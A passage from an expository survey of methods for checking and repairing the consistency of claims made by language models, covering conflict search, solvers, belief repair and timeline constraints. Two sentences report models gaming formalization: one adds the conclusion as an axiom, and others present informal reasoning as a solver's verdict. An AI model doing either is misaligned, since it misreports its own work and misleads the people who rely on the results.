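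The energy method helped more with locating the wrong answers. On Set-LConVQA, SC-Energy identified all the wrong answers and no others in 92.3% of cases, compared with 78.4% for the ordinary classifier and 73.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o found nearly all the wrong answers (recall 0.985) but also flagged some correct ones (precision 0.846).

Another test used sets of GPT-4o's own answers to related questions about cause and effect. SC-Energy classified 68.7% of the sets correctly, while GPT-4o, judging its own answers, classified 59.9% correctly. Since 51.1% of the sets were consistent, calling every set consistent would have achieved that score. A capable judge model seems the better choice for texts that don't resemble the training data, while a trained scorer makes more sense for checking many similar texts cheaply.

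### Searching for the conflict

A tester who knows that a list of 30 claims is inconsistent still has to find the claims that conflict. Checking each half of the list separately can miss the conflict, because it may involve claims from both halves. QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, avoids this by including one half in every check while it searches the other. Rodler (2020) proves in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* that the algorithm always returns a minimal conflict if one exists and the judge makes no mistakes.

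Take the three claims about the warehouse fire and mix them with five harmless ones:

1. The warehouse stored paper.
2. The building had two floors.
3. The fire began before the alarm rang.
4. The alarm rang before the guard came.
5. Nobody was hurt.
6. Two fire engines attended.
7. The guard came before the fire began.
8. The roof collapsed.

The search takes ten calls:

| Call | Claims that the judge sees | Verdict | Conclusion |
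|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | Inconsistent | There is a conflict |
| 2 | 1–4 | Consistent | It needs something from 5–8 |
| 3 | 1–6 | Consistent | It needs 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 1–7 | Inconsistent | 7 belongs to it, and 8 can go |
| 5 | 1–4 and 7 | Inconsistent | 5 and 6 can go |
| 6 | 7 | Consistent | 7 needs something from 1–4 |
| 7 | 1, 2 and 7 | Consistent | It needs 3 or 4 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3 and 7 | Consistent | 4 belongs to it |
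| 9 | 1, 2, 4 and 7 | Consistent | 3 belongs to it |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 7 | Inconsistent | 1 and 2 can go |

Call 4 shows how the search identifies a member of the conflict. Claims 1 to 6 are consistent, and adding claim 7 makes them inconsistent, so claim 7 must be part of a conflict. The search keeps it in every later call. Comparing all 28 pairs would have taken more work and found no conflict.

The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the list. Each time the search splits a group that contains a member of the conflict, it makes at most two more calls, and 30 claims take at most five rounds of halving. Including the first call on the whole list, a search among 30 claims takes at most 19 calls for a conflict of two and 25 for a conflict of three. Any method based on yes-or-no answers must sometimes make at least 12 calls to locate a conflict of three, because 30 claims contain 4,060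 groups of three and 11 answers can distinguish only 2,048 possibilities.

Larger conflicts take more calls to locate. In the staffing puzzle with ten workers and nine shifts, all 45 claims belong to the conflict, and the search could take 89 calls. That number is manageable, but in some of those calls the judge would have to correctly label 44 tightly linked claims as consistent.

QuickXplain also accepts background statements, which stay in every call but never appear in the result. In the Keller example, a tester could make the premises about clocks and driving speed background statements, and the search could then return the departure, the distance and the arrival as the conflict. If the tester includes the premises among the claims instead, the result can show which premises the conflict depends on, and the reader can decide whether to accept them.

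Rodler's proof assumes a perfect judge, but language models make mistakes. If each verdict has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten verdicts in the example are right is about 60%, and for 25 calls it falls to about 28%. A single error can ruin the search. If the judge wrongly called claims 1–4 inconsistent at call 2, the search would discard claims 5–8 and could no longer find claim 7. A tester can check the result by asking the judge about each pair within the reported group of three. If any pair is inconsistent, the reported conflict is not minimal, and a person should look at it before anyone deletes a claim.

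### Repairing the list

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) introduces QXR, a method that uses this search to repair a list while keeping as many claims as possible. The judge model first labels the list "consistent" or "inconsistent". If the label is "inconsistent", QuickXplain finds a minimal conflict and QXR removes a claim from it. The process repeats until the judge labels the list "consistent".

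The general version can handle several groups of claims at once, such as all the claims about one person or from one document. It finds one conflict in each inconsistent group, then removes a small hitting set, which is a set of claims that includes at least one from each of these conflicts. To build it, QXR repeatedly picks the claim that occurs in the most conflicts from which it hasn't yet picked a claim. With *m* conflicts, this quick method removes at most 1 + ln *m* times as many claims as the smallest possible hitting set contains, or about 3.3 times as many for ten conflicts.

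Finding the best repair is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the list grows. One reason is that the claims can encode any constraint puzzle, so even deciding whether they are consistent may be hard. Another is that a list can contain an enormous number of overlapping conflicts, and finding the fewest deletions that resolve them all is itself hard. Repair is easier when the claims fall into unrelated groups, because each group can be repaired separately.

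QXR avoids listing every conflict. With a perfect judge, He and colleagues prove that the number of calls is at most

*O*(*I* · *m* · *k* log *N*),

where *I* is the number of rounds, *m* here is the number of groups, *k* is the size of the largest conflict found and *N* is the number of claims. The *O* means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. For a single list of 28 claims with four separate contradictory pairs, the earlier count gives at most 19 calls in each of four rounds and one final check, or 77 in all. Comparing every pair would take 378.

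In their experiments, He and colleagues treated each list as a single group, so each round found one conflict and the hitting set was one claim from it. This can lead to needless deletions when conflicts overlap. In Rodler's eight-item example, items 3, 4 and 7 form one conflict and items 4, 5 and 8 form another. The search returns only the first. Removing item 4 would break both conflicts, but QXR has not yet found the second. If it removes item 3 or 7 instead, it must make another deletion later.

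The final check also limits QXR, which starts and stops based on the judge's verdict on the whole list. If the judge misses a conflict at that step, no search begins. If it wrongly flags one, QXR searches anyway and may delete a good claim.

### How many valid claims survive

He and colleagues compared QXR with direct judging, in which the model receives the whole list once and returns the claims to keep. They built the lists from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. VitaminC draws on Wikipedia edits in which a small change reverses a fact. Each VitaminC list contained 24 to 32 claims, with two to six planted contradictions. The FEVER lists contained 20 to 62 claims, including up to eight false ones and the evidence against them.

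Recall here is the share of the claims in a correct repair that the method kept, and precision is the share of the kept claims that belong in that repair. When several repairs were equally small, the scoring used the one closest to the method's answer.

Direct judging usually deleted too much. On VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 0.997 but a recall of only 0.617. An average list had about 24 valid claims, so the model kept about 15 of them and threw away nine to fix four contradictions. With QXR, the same model kept about 23, a recall of 0.957, while precision fell slightly to 0.975. For Claude Opus 4.6, recall rose from 0.574 to 0.968. The F1 scores were:

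| Judge model | VitaminC, direct | VitaminC, QXR | FEVER, direct | FEVER, QXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.912 | 0.965 | 0.889 | 0.980 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.915 | 0.960 | 0.907 | 0.978 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.762 | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.611 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.964 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.897 | 0.983 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.954 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.985 |
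| Mistral Large 2 | 0.739 | 0.972 | 0.865 | 0.976 |

Most claims are valid, so a program that deletes nothing would score an F1 of about 0.92 on VitaminC and 0.94 on FEVER, estimated from the average list sizes and numbers of necessary deletions. QXR scored higher than this with every model, while direct judging scored lower with six of the seven models on VitaminC. Because deleting nothing leaves every contradiction in place, a high F1 on these lists is weak evidence that the result is consistent.

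Even QXR left some contradictions. Sonnet 4.5's precision of 0.975 on VitaminC corresponds to about 0.6 surplus claims per repaired list. The scoring accepts removing either side of a contradiction, so a surplus claim generally means both sides are still there. Precision and recall are computed over individual claims, so they don't give the set-level score, the share of lists that ended up fully consistent.

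Opus 4.6's large gain on VitaminC needs a different explanation from Sonnet's. Its direct precision was only 0.654, whereas a program that deleted nothing would get about 0.86. Deleting too many valid claims at random would not lower precision that far. The prompt required the model to copy the full text of every claim it kept, and failures to do so would lower both precision and recall. That seems a likelier cause, especially as Opus did very well on FEVER. If so, part of QXR's advantage here comes from needing only a one-word answer to each call.

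On FEVER, direct judging with Opus 4.6 scored 0.989 and QXR scored 0.964, and direct judging also had higher precision and recall. He and colleagues suggest that FEVER's conflicts are often simpler, and conclude that QXR is not necessarily better when direct judging is already reliable. When a strong judge can repair the list in one call, dozens of further calls add little, and each may introduce an error.

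Changing the prompt for direct judging did not reliably help. On a subset of the VitaminC lists, He and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning, worked examples, splitting the task into stages, and a "self-consistency"-style prompt. Recall usually stayed well below QXR's. But with the plain prompt, Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 0.958 on this subset and 0.915 on all the lists, where QXR scored 0.960. The size of QXR's lead therefore depends partly on which lists are tested.

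The third test used RAMDocs, a benchmark from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) that pairs questions with conflicting documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents before it answers. He and colleagues divided the documents into 30 claims per question, with ten known conflicts. QXR raised the F1 of four of the five models by between 4 and 14 points. The exception was Sonnet 4.5, whose F1 fell from 0.882 with direct judging to 0.870 with QXR. Its recall rose from 0.814 to 0.854, but its F1 still fell because its precision dropped from 0.962 to 0.887.

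These tests don't show that QXR can find conflicts that appear only among three or more claims. Every planted contradiction in VitaminC is a pair, so a good pairwise check could find all of them. He and colleagues did not run one, arguing that pairwise checks cannot guarantee consistency and do not by themselves return a repaired list. That is true in general, but on VitaminC a pairwise check followed by the same removal step would have been a fair baseline. In FEVER, a false claim conflicts with a set of evidence that may contain several sentences, but the results don't separate larger conflicts from pairs. A better test would plant circles like the one in the fire report and record how often the search returns exactly the right three claims.

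### When the deleted claim is true

He and colleagues warn that automatic repair may suppress valid or minority evidence. Trying to delete as few claims as possible makes this more likely. Suppose three newspapers copy an agency report that a flood reached a road on Wednesday, but a road worker logged its arrival as Monday. Restoring consistency takes one deletion if the log entry goes and three if the newspaper claims go, so the smallest repair removes the log entry, even if the worker was there and the agency got the day wrong.

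The scoring in these experiments would not expose such a mistake. In VitaminC, removing either side of a planted contradiction counts as correct, so a method could delete the true claim every time and still get a perfect score.

In other cases neither claim is wrong. RAMDocs mixes false documents with ambiguous questions that have several valid answers. If two people are called Tom Reed, documents about their different jobs may look contradictory, and a repair that removes one of the documents deletes correct information. The goal in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* is for a system to ignore the misinformation but keep the evidence for every valid answer. The paper's method, MADAM-RAG, scored only 34.4 on RAMDocs, so this is hard even for a system designed to do it.

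He and colleagues suggest giving each claim a weight and minimising the total weight of the deleted claims instead of their number. Removing a claim from a reliable source would then add more to the total than removing one from a doubtful source. In the flood example, the tester could also treat the three newspaper reports as one source, since they all rely on the same agency. However, a judge model given only the claims cannot supply good weights.

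Testing often doesn't require deleting claims. QXR can return the conflicts it found along with the repaired list. A report that the worker's log and the newspapers conflict about Monday and Wednesday is more useful to an editor than a consistent text that leaves out the log.

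## Translating claims into logic and running a solver

A judge model reads claims in ordinary language, and any of its verdicts may be wrong. A solver is a program that instead takes constraints written as formulas and decides whether they are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of values meets all of them. If they are, the solver returns such an assignment, which a person can check by hand. If not, many solvers can return an unsat core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all be met together. *LTLGuard* (2026) notes that both outputs help explain the verdict. A core may include constraints that aren't needed for the conflict, so a tester who wants a minimal conflict may have to shrink it.

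A basic solver sets one variable, works out what that choice forces, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables. Apart from bugs, its verdict is exact for the formulas it receives, although on a hard problem it may run out of time and return "unknown". Using a solver therefore removes most errors in reasoning, but sentences can still be misread when they are translated into formulas. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, describe this as moving the problem to the translation.

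### One rota, from sentences to a repair

Suppose a model writes this notice for a clinic:

> A doctor will be on call every day from Monday to Friday. No doctor will be on call for more than two days. Petra is away all week. Imran is on call on Monday, and Julia is on call on Friday.

The tester adds the premises that Imran, Julia and Petra are the only doctors and that a doctor who is away is not on call. The tester then gives each doctor one variable per day, which is 1 if the doctor is on call that day and 0 if not. For example, *I*<sub>Mon</sub> = 1 means Imran is on call on Monday.

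| Claim | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 1. A doctor is on call every day. | *I*<sub>d</sub> + *J*<sub>d</sub> + *P*<sub>d</sub> ≥ 1 for each day *d* |
| 2. No doctor is on call for more than two days. | *I*<sub>Mon</sub> + … + *I*<sub>Fri</sub> ≤ 2, and the same for *J* and *P* |
| 3. Petra is away all week. | *P*<sub>d</sub> = 0 for each day *d* |
| 4. Imran is on call on Monday. | *I*<sub>Mon</sub> = 1 |
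| 5. Julia is on call on Friday. | *J*<sub>Fri</sub> = 1 |

The solver returns "unsatisfiable". With Petra away, Imran and Julia have five days to cover and can cover only four.

The simplest way to find the conflicting group is to leave out one claim at a time. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) uses this method, called deletion filtering. Leaving out any one of claims 1, 2 and 3 makes the rest satisfiable, so all three stay. The set is still unsatisfiable without claim 4, and then without claim 5 as well, so both go. The remaining claims, 1, 2 and 3, are a minimal conflict that no comparison of pairs would find. This method takes one check per claim, whereas QuickXplain needs fewer when a long list contains a small conflict.

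The three claims became 13 formulas, and the conflict involves all of them except Petra's own two-day limit. Labelling each formula with its claim's number lets the tester report three sentences instead of 12 inequalities.

Raising the limit in claim 2 to three days makes the notice consistent. The solver then returns a rota, such as Imran from Monday to Wednesday and Julia on Thursday and Friday. Bringing Petra back for a day would also work, and there is no logical reason to prefer either change.

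But suppose the notice had read "more than two days in a row" and the translation had dropped "in a row". Then the notice would be consistent, since Imran could take Monday, Tuesday and Thursday and Julia the other two days. Only the formula would need repair. The solver's output is the same in both cases, so the tester has to compare the three formulas with the original sentences.

### How translations go wrong

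Sarkar tested whether language models can make that comparison. The test used 77 problems of seven kinds, including seating plans, timetables and duty rosters, and 14 of the problems had no solution. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, translated the problems well enough to get every result right in six of the kinds. At first it failed on all 12 duty rosters, which need counting constraints like those in claims 1 and 2. When a translation was unsatisfiable, the model received the minimal conflict and could revise its formulas. After revision, four of the 12 rosters gave the right result. In one roster, the model found that it had made the staffing requirement for the last day stricter than the text did.

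In a consistency test, letting a model revise its formulas could turn a contradictory text into a consistent set of formulas. When a weaker model was told only that its formulas had no solution, it went on to produce a "solution" for 79% of the impossible problems. When it was shown the conflicting constraints, that fell to 7%, or one problem in 14. Gemma was also more accurate without a solver, getting 98.7% of the problems right by reasoning step by step, against 89.6% with the solver and repair.

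A formula with a missing bracket does little harm, because the solver rejects it. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore separates translations that fail to run from those that run but have the wrong meaning. Clark and Katz counted both kinds of error in 3,000 translations that three small, older models made of long sentences. Of these, 1,288 were malformed and only 692 were correct, so about 60% of the formulas that a solver could parse were wrong. The same models translated between 66% and 74% of simpler sentences correctly. Asking a model to check the formulas helped little. The best judge of the three accepted 98.8% of correct formulas, but it also accepted half of the formulas with a single planted error.

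Some errors change what the premises imply. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, had to translate the premises first and then prove conclusions from that translation. In 107 of 909 runs it added an axiom, most often the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, made its errors during the translation. For example, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a judge model missed the change. An added axiom can make the solver report a contradiction that isn't in the text, and a mistranslated relation can make it miss a real one.

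Premises contradict one another if a statement and its negation are each unsatisfiable together with them. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains a model to recognise this sign and then test the premises alone. In one example, the model traced the contradiction to rules it had added about rabbits, squirrels and turtles. Kim and colleagues used a similar sign, proofs of both a conclusion and its negation, to find seven problems with contradictory premises in FOLIO, a published logic benchmark. A consistency test should run the solver on the background premises before adding any claims from the text.

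Many sentences also have more than one correct translation. "Every student read a book" may mean that all of them read the same book or that each read some book. Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had several legitimate readings. Their program uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible readings, and accepts a model's formula only if Z3 proves it equivalent to one of them. On three benchmarks, conclusions drawn only from accepted formulas were always correct, but the method answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions, because it can't answer a question if even one premise is unconfirmed. A test of joint consistency has the same difficulty, which would probably be worse for a report of a hundred claims in free prose than for the benchmarks' short, regular sentences.

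Before translation, someone has to decide which claims concern the same thing. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, using parity constraints like those in the ring of "same" and "different" claims. Twelve laboratories had repeated one another's experiments, and the model had to work out which of them had recorded every increase as a decrease and every decrease as an increase. No answer fitted all 24 constraints, but one fitted 23.

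Given the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found that answer in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When the same constraints appeared as laboratory reports, and a slightly worse answer fit expected biology better, the rates fell to 65% and 27%. Asking Claude to formalise the reports raised its rate to 44%, and adding a further sentence saying that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised it to 92%. Neither model had a solver, and both could do the logic without one. A solver would not have corrected a misreading of the reports, because it would have received the wrong constraints.

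The tester also has to run the solver rather than ask a model to predict its output. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and then state the verdict a solver would give. Depending on the model, between 15.3% and 52.5% of the verdicts differed from those of the solver Z3 in a way that showed the model had reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's. Some of these verdicts were still right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 83.0% of the statements correctly when it stated the verdicts itself, while Z3 classified 74.5% correctly using the translations. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has followed the formulas.

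### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, applied a solver to the answers of Macaw, the model from the sparrow example. They asked Macaw yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants and collected 2,612 rules. They checked 1,836 of the rules by hand (such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail") and derived the rest from existing taxonomies (such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird"). Every answer and rule had a weight, and the solver, Z3, chose truth values that minimized the total weight of the answers and rules violated, a task called weighted MaxSAT. When Macaw answered that a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate, the solver rejected "vertebrate", because rejecting "plant" would also have clashed with "a pine is a tree". F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and the final answers satisfied about 95% of the rules that applied to them.

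BeliefBank works only where someone has supplied rules. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which gets its constraints from an entailment classifier that compares pairs of answers. On questions from the BeliefBank data, ConCoRD raised Macaw's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and the share of applicable rules satisfied from 0.835 to 0.920. Using BeliefBank's own rules instead gave a slightly higher share, 0.934, but a lower F1, 0.862.

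Each of ConCoRD's constraints between questions links only two answers, so it cannot represent a conflict that appears only when three or more answers are combined. Nearly all the rules in BeliefBank also link only two claims. The exceptions are weak backward rules of the form "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or …", which discourage the solver from marking everything false. Neither system could express a conflict between a departure time, a distance and an arrival time. The sparrow example that opens the ConCoRD paper is also a conflict between three answers, unless background knowledge supplies one of them. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit with rules that join several premises, such as "a giraffe is a mammal" and "mammals give live birth". Consistency rose by 8 to 11 percentage points without loss of accuracy.

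### Checking every answer against a case file

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, check consistency while a model is still answering. Their benchmark has 390 case files, each a set of premises about a situation such as a schedule, a diagnosis or a system of access rights. Relations are the subject of 120 files, 100 concern times and capacities, 80 concern policies, and 90 deliberately leave information out. The files come with 2,450 bundles of about five linked questions each. For each question, the model decides whether the premises entail a statement, contradict it or leave it unknown.

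The method works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a second prompt turns the answer into a formula called a commitment. For a statement χ, "entailed" becomes χ, "contradicted" becomes ¬χ (not χ), and "unknown" adds nothing.
2. A solver checks the premises φ(*P*) together with all the commitments so far:

   *B*<sub>t</sub> = φ(*P*) ∧ ψ<sub>1</sub> ∧ … ∧ ψ<sub>t</sub>,

   where ψ<sub>t</sub> is the commitment from answer *t* and ∧ means "and".
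3. If *B*<sub>t</sub> is unsatisfiable, the solver returns the conflicting commitments. The model sees them and proposes a new label, a weaker commitment or the withdrawal of an earlier one. The method prefers repairs that withdraw as few earlier commitments as possible.
4. After two failed attempts, the method drops the new commitment and changes the answer to "unknown".

Salla and colleagues define four metrics for whole bundles:

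- **SetConsRate**, the set-level score, is the share of bundles whose premises and commitments are satisfiable after the last answer.
- **AUC-PrefixCons** is the share of steps at which *B*<sub>t</sub> is satisfiable.
- **ContradictionDensity** is the share of steps at which a satisfiable set becomes unsatisfiable.
- **RevisionCost** is the average number of commitments that must change to make the set satisfiable again.

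Suppose a bundle of five answers becomes unsatisfiable at the fourth, and nobody repairs it. The fifth answer cannot undo the conflict, so the bundle fails on SetConsRate. Its prefix score is 3/5 and its contradiction density is 1/5. If changing one commitment would resolve the conflict, the bundle's revision cost is 1.

DeepSeek-R1's SetConsRate rose from 0.56 to 0.94 with checking and repair, and its accuracy on single questions rose from 0.80 to 0.85. Four other open models improved by similar amounts:

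| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with repair | SetConsRate, direct | SetConsRate, check only | SetConsRate, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

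The accuracy gain doesn't require a solver. When prompted to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of 0.84, but its SetConsRate was only 0.60. Majority voting over samples also left SetConsRate far below the solver's result. Checking and repair took 1.55 times as long as answering directly.

Salla and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time. Averaged over the five models, SetConsRate was 0.52 without a solver and 0.84 when the method changed conflicting answers to "unknown". It reached 0.88 when the model could try again and 0.91 when the model also saw the conflicting commitments. So detecting conflicts and withdrawing answers accounted for 32 of the 39 points gained. Allowing only one repair attempt instead of two lowered the score by two points, as did forbidding changes to earlier answers.

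### How far to trust the 0.94

The method keeps changing answers until a solver finds them satisfiable, which is also what SetConsRate measures, so a large rise in the score is almost guaranteed. Dropping every conflicting commitment should bring the score to 1. The paper only partly explains why the score falls short, noting that the method abandons a repair that would drop more than three earlier commitments. A more independent score would apply the final labels to the formal versions supplied with the benchmark instead of the formulas that the model extracted.

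SetConsRate also counts errors that involve only one answer. If the premises entail a statement and the model labels it "contradicted", the set is unsatisfiable regardless of the other answers. This is a mistake about the case file rather than a contradiction between answers. Reporting how many conflicts involve one answer and how many involve several would separate the two kinds of error.

A model can get a perfect SetConsRate by answering "unknown" to everything, since that answer commits it to nothing. Salla and colleagues respond that the share of "unknown" answers barely changed. For DeepSeek-R1, it went from 18% to 19% with checking alone, while SetConsRate rose from 0.62 to 0.92. These figures are hard to reconcile. Making 30 more bundles in every hundred consistent by changing at least one of about five answers in each to "unknown" should raise the share by about six points, unless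 other answers changed from "unknown" to something else.

Two of the paper's tables give different figures for the same comparison. DeepSeek-R1's direct accuracy is 0.80 in one and 0.68 in the other, and its SetConsRate with repair is 0.94 in one and 0.97 in the other. Both tables show a large rise in SetConsRate, but the exact figures are uncertain. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of its answer key. It describes all labels as solver-verified, but its account of the procedure reports solver checks on a sample of 50 cases. For the other 340, it relies on agreement between three annotators, which was high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

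Extraction adds another source of error. The text describes a hand-checked sample of 100 cases, 25 from each domain, with eight failures, but the counts in the results table add up to 12 failures in 160 cases, 40 from each domain. Both give an error rate of about 8%. If that rate applies to each commitment and errors are independent, a bundle of four commitments has roughly a one-in-four chance of containing a wrong formula.

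Salla and colleagues argue that these failures are harmless because they all led to "unknown". An "unknown" avoids a false commitment, but it also makes the bundle easier to satisfy, which raises the score. Three of the eight failures also left out part of what the answer implied. A formula with a missing part normally runs without an error message, and the solver may miss a real conflict.

Models are also inconsistent on other benchmarks. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* uses the Z3 solver to verify its answer key. Seven models accepted a set of premises in separate conversations but denied what follows from them in 17% to 58% of cases. In *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, a repair method based on an entailment classifier raised set-level consistency by an average of 6.6 points across 17 models. This gain is smaller than the one on the case files, but the questions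 differ, so the gap does not show how much a solver adds.

### What resists translation

Vague words have no exact translation into logic. One contract clause in Wang and colleagues' data requires the recipient to return documents "promptly". The contract states no time limit, so it is unclear whether returning them after ten days breaks the clause. The tester can add a limit as a premise, but the verdict then depends on the limit chosen. Even people trained in formal reasoning disagree about what a clause strictly implies. Wang and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 81% of the examples. When the team relabelled 400 examples by strict logic, they found that 71 supposed entailments and 18 supposed contradictions needed an assumption the contract did not contain.

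*Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) leaves some constraints in ordinary language. A solver handles the logical structure, and a language model judges whether a text meets the remaining constraints. This covers more of a document, but the solver's guarantee doesn't apply to the parts the model judges.

General rules with exceptions cause false conflicts. Few readers would see a contradiction in "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly", but the three cannot all be true if the first means every bird and penguins exist. The tester can write the exceptions into the rule if they are known. BeliefBank instead gave its rules weights, so that a solver could break a weak rule for a small penalty. But many small penalties can add up to more than a large one. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and the solver reversed this because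 rats have tails and catch mice. A weighted solver also returns the least bad compromise for any set of claims, so the tester must decide how much violated weight counts as inconsistency.

Claims about probability need a different encoding. As in the lottery, "this doctor will probably have Monday off" can be true of each of the three doctors, even though one of them must be on call. If the translation drops "probably", the solver reports a false conflict. Treating "probably" as "possibly" avoids this but can hide real conflicts.

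An exact test gives every combination of true and false claims its own probability, requires these probabilities to add up to 1, and writes "probably" as "more than 50%". An arithmetic solver can then determine whether any assignment of probabilities meets these constraints. Three claims need only eight probabilities, but the number doubles with each added claim. Someone also has to choose the threshold for "probably", and the result can change if it is, say, 70% instead of 50%.

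## Checking timelines

Claims about time are easier to translate into logic than most, because a short list of relations covers every way two events can be related in time. Most later work uses the list from *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (Allen, 1983). Its relations compare events with each other instead of placing them on a calendar, because much of what people know about time has no date, as in "we found the letter while John was away".

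Each event is an interval with a start and a later end. If *A*⁻ is the start of event A and *A*⁺ is its end, the relations are:

| Relation | Converse | Comparison of endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | B after A | *A*⁺ < *B*⁻ |
| A meets B | B met by A | *A*⁺ = *B*⁻ |
| A overlaps B | B overlapped by A | *A*⁻ < *B*⁻ < *A*⁺ < *B*⁺ |
| A starts B | B started by A | *A*⁻ = *B*⁻ and *A*⁺ < *B*⁺ |
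| A during B | B contains A | *B*⁻ < *A*⁻ and *A*⁺ < *B*⁺ |
| A finishes B | B finished by A | *B*⁻ < *A*⁻ and *A*⁺ = *B*⁺ |
| A equals B | B equals A | *A*⁻ = *B*⁻ and *A*⁺ = *B*⁺ |

Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two time intervals. The thirteen are "equals", six other relations, and the converses of those six. Some have narrower meanings than the everyday words. "Before" requires a gap, so if a light is off and then turned on, the time it was off "meets" the time it was on, because there is no gap between them. "Overlaps" requires the first event to start first and to end while the second is still going on.

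### A loop among three events

Suppose a report on a leaking tank contains these claims:

- The inspection (A) ended before the leak (B) began.
- The leak began and ended during the night shift (C).
- The night shift ended before the inspection began.

In Allen's terms, A is before B, B is during C, and C is before A. Together the endpoints give

*A*⁺ < *B*⁻ < *B*⁺ < *C*⁺ < *A*⁻ < *A*⁺.

The first, third and fourth comparisons come from the three claims, and the other two hold because every event ends after it starts. The chain begins and ends with *A*⁺, so the three claims together imply that the inspection ended before it ended.

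Any two of the claims are compatible. Suppose the night shift runs from 22:00 to 6:00. An inspection at 23:00 and a leak at 2:00 satisfy the first and second claims. A leak at 2:00 and an inspection at 9:00 satisfy the second and third. An inspection at 9:00 and a leak at 14:00 satisfy the first and third.

A program can check a timeline by merging endpoints that must coincide and drawing an arrow from each endpoint to every endpoint that must come later. The claims are jointly consistent if the arrows form no loop. If each arrow is labeled with the number of its claim, the labels in a loop identify the claims that conflict.

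Allen's own method combines the relations between intervals instead of comparing their endpoints. If A is before B and B is during C, then A must be before C, meet it, overlap it, start it or be during it. The third claim, that A is after C, therefore contradicts the other two.

### Adding durations

The same approach works for durations if each arrow carries a number. The conflict over Keller's drive to Belmont is a simple case. Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, give a longer example about two men travelling to work:

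1. John left home between 7:10 and 7:20.
2. John's bus journey took at least 60 minutes.
3. John arrived at work 10 to 20 minutes after Fred left home.
4. Fred's carpool journey took 40 to 50 minutes.
5. Fred arrived at work between 8:00 and 8:10.

John must have arrived at 8:10 or later, so Fred must have left at 7:50 or later and arrived at 8:30 or later, which is at least 20 minutes too late for claim 5. Any four of the claims are compatible, so the five together form a minimal conflict.

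To find it, a program writes each limit as an upper bound on the difference between two times. Let *J* be John's journey and *F* Fred's, in minutes after 7:00:

*F*⁺ ≤ 70, *F*⁻ ≤ *F*⁺ − 40, *J*⁺ ≤ *F*⁻ + 20, *J*⁻ ≤ *J*⁺ − 60, 0 ≤ *J*⁻ − 10.

These bounds form a loop that starts and ends at 7:00, and they add up to 70 − 40 + 20 − 60 − 10 = −20. The claims therefore imply that 7:00 is at least 20 minutes before itself, so they cannot all be true. A set of such bounds is consistent exactly when no loop has a negative total, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can check this in time proportional to the cube of the number of time points. If John drove instead, which takes 30 to 40 minutes, the claims would be consistent, since John could travel from 7:20 to 7:50 and Fred from 7:30 to 8:10.

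Clock times can produce false conflicts because people round them. A text may say that an alarm and a phone call both came at 9:14 and that the alarm came first. *The Largest Tractable Subclass of Multi-Scale Allen Temporal Reasoning* (Cohen-Solal, 2026) gives rules for moving between time scales. "Before" in seconds becomes "before or equal" in minutes, and events that are "equal" in minutes can be in any order in seconds. A tester who enters both events as exactly 9:14:00 creates a contradiction that isn't in the text.

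### When the check is fast

The checks above are fast because each claim allows only one of the thirteen relations or one range of durations. Claims that allow alternatives can make the problem much harder. If a hospital record lists two operations by the same surgeon without giving their order, the relation is "before or after", and a program may have to try both orders. Ten such pairs give 1,024 combinations.

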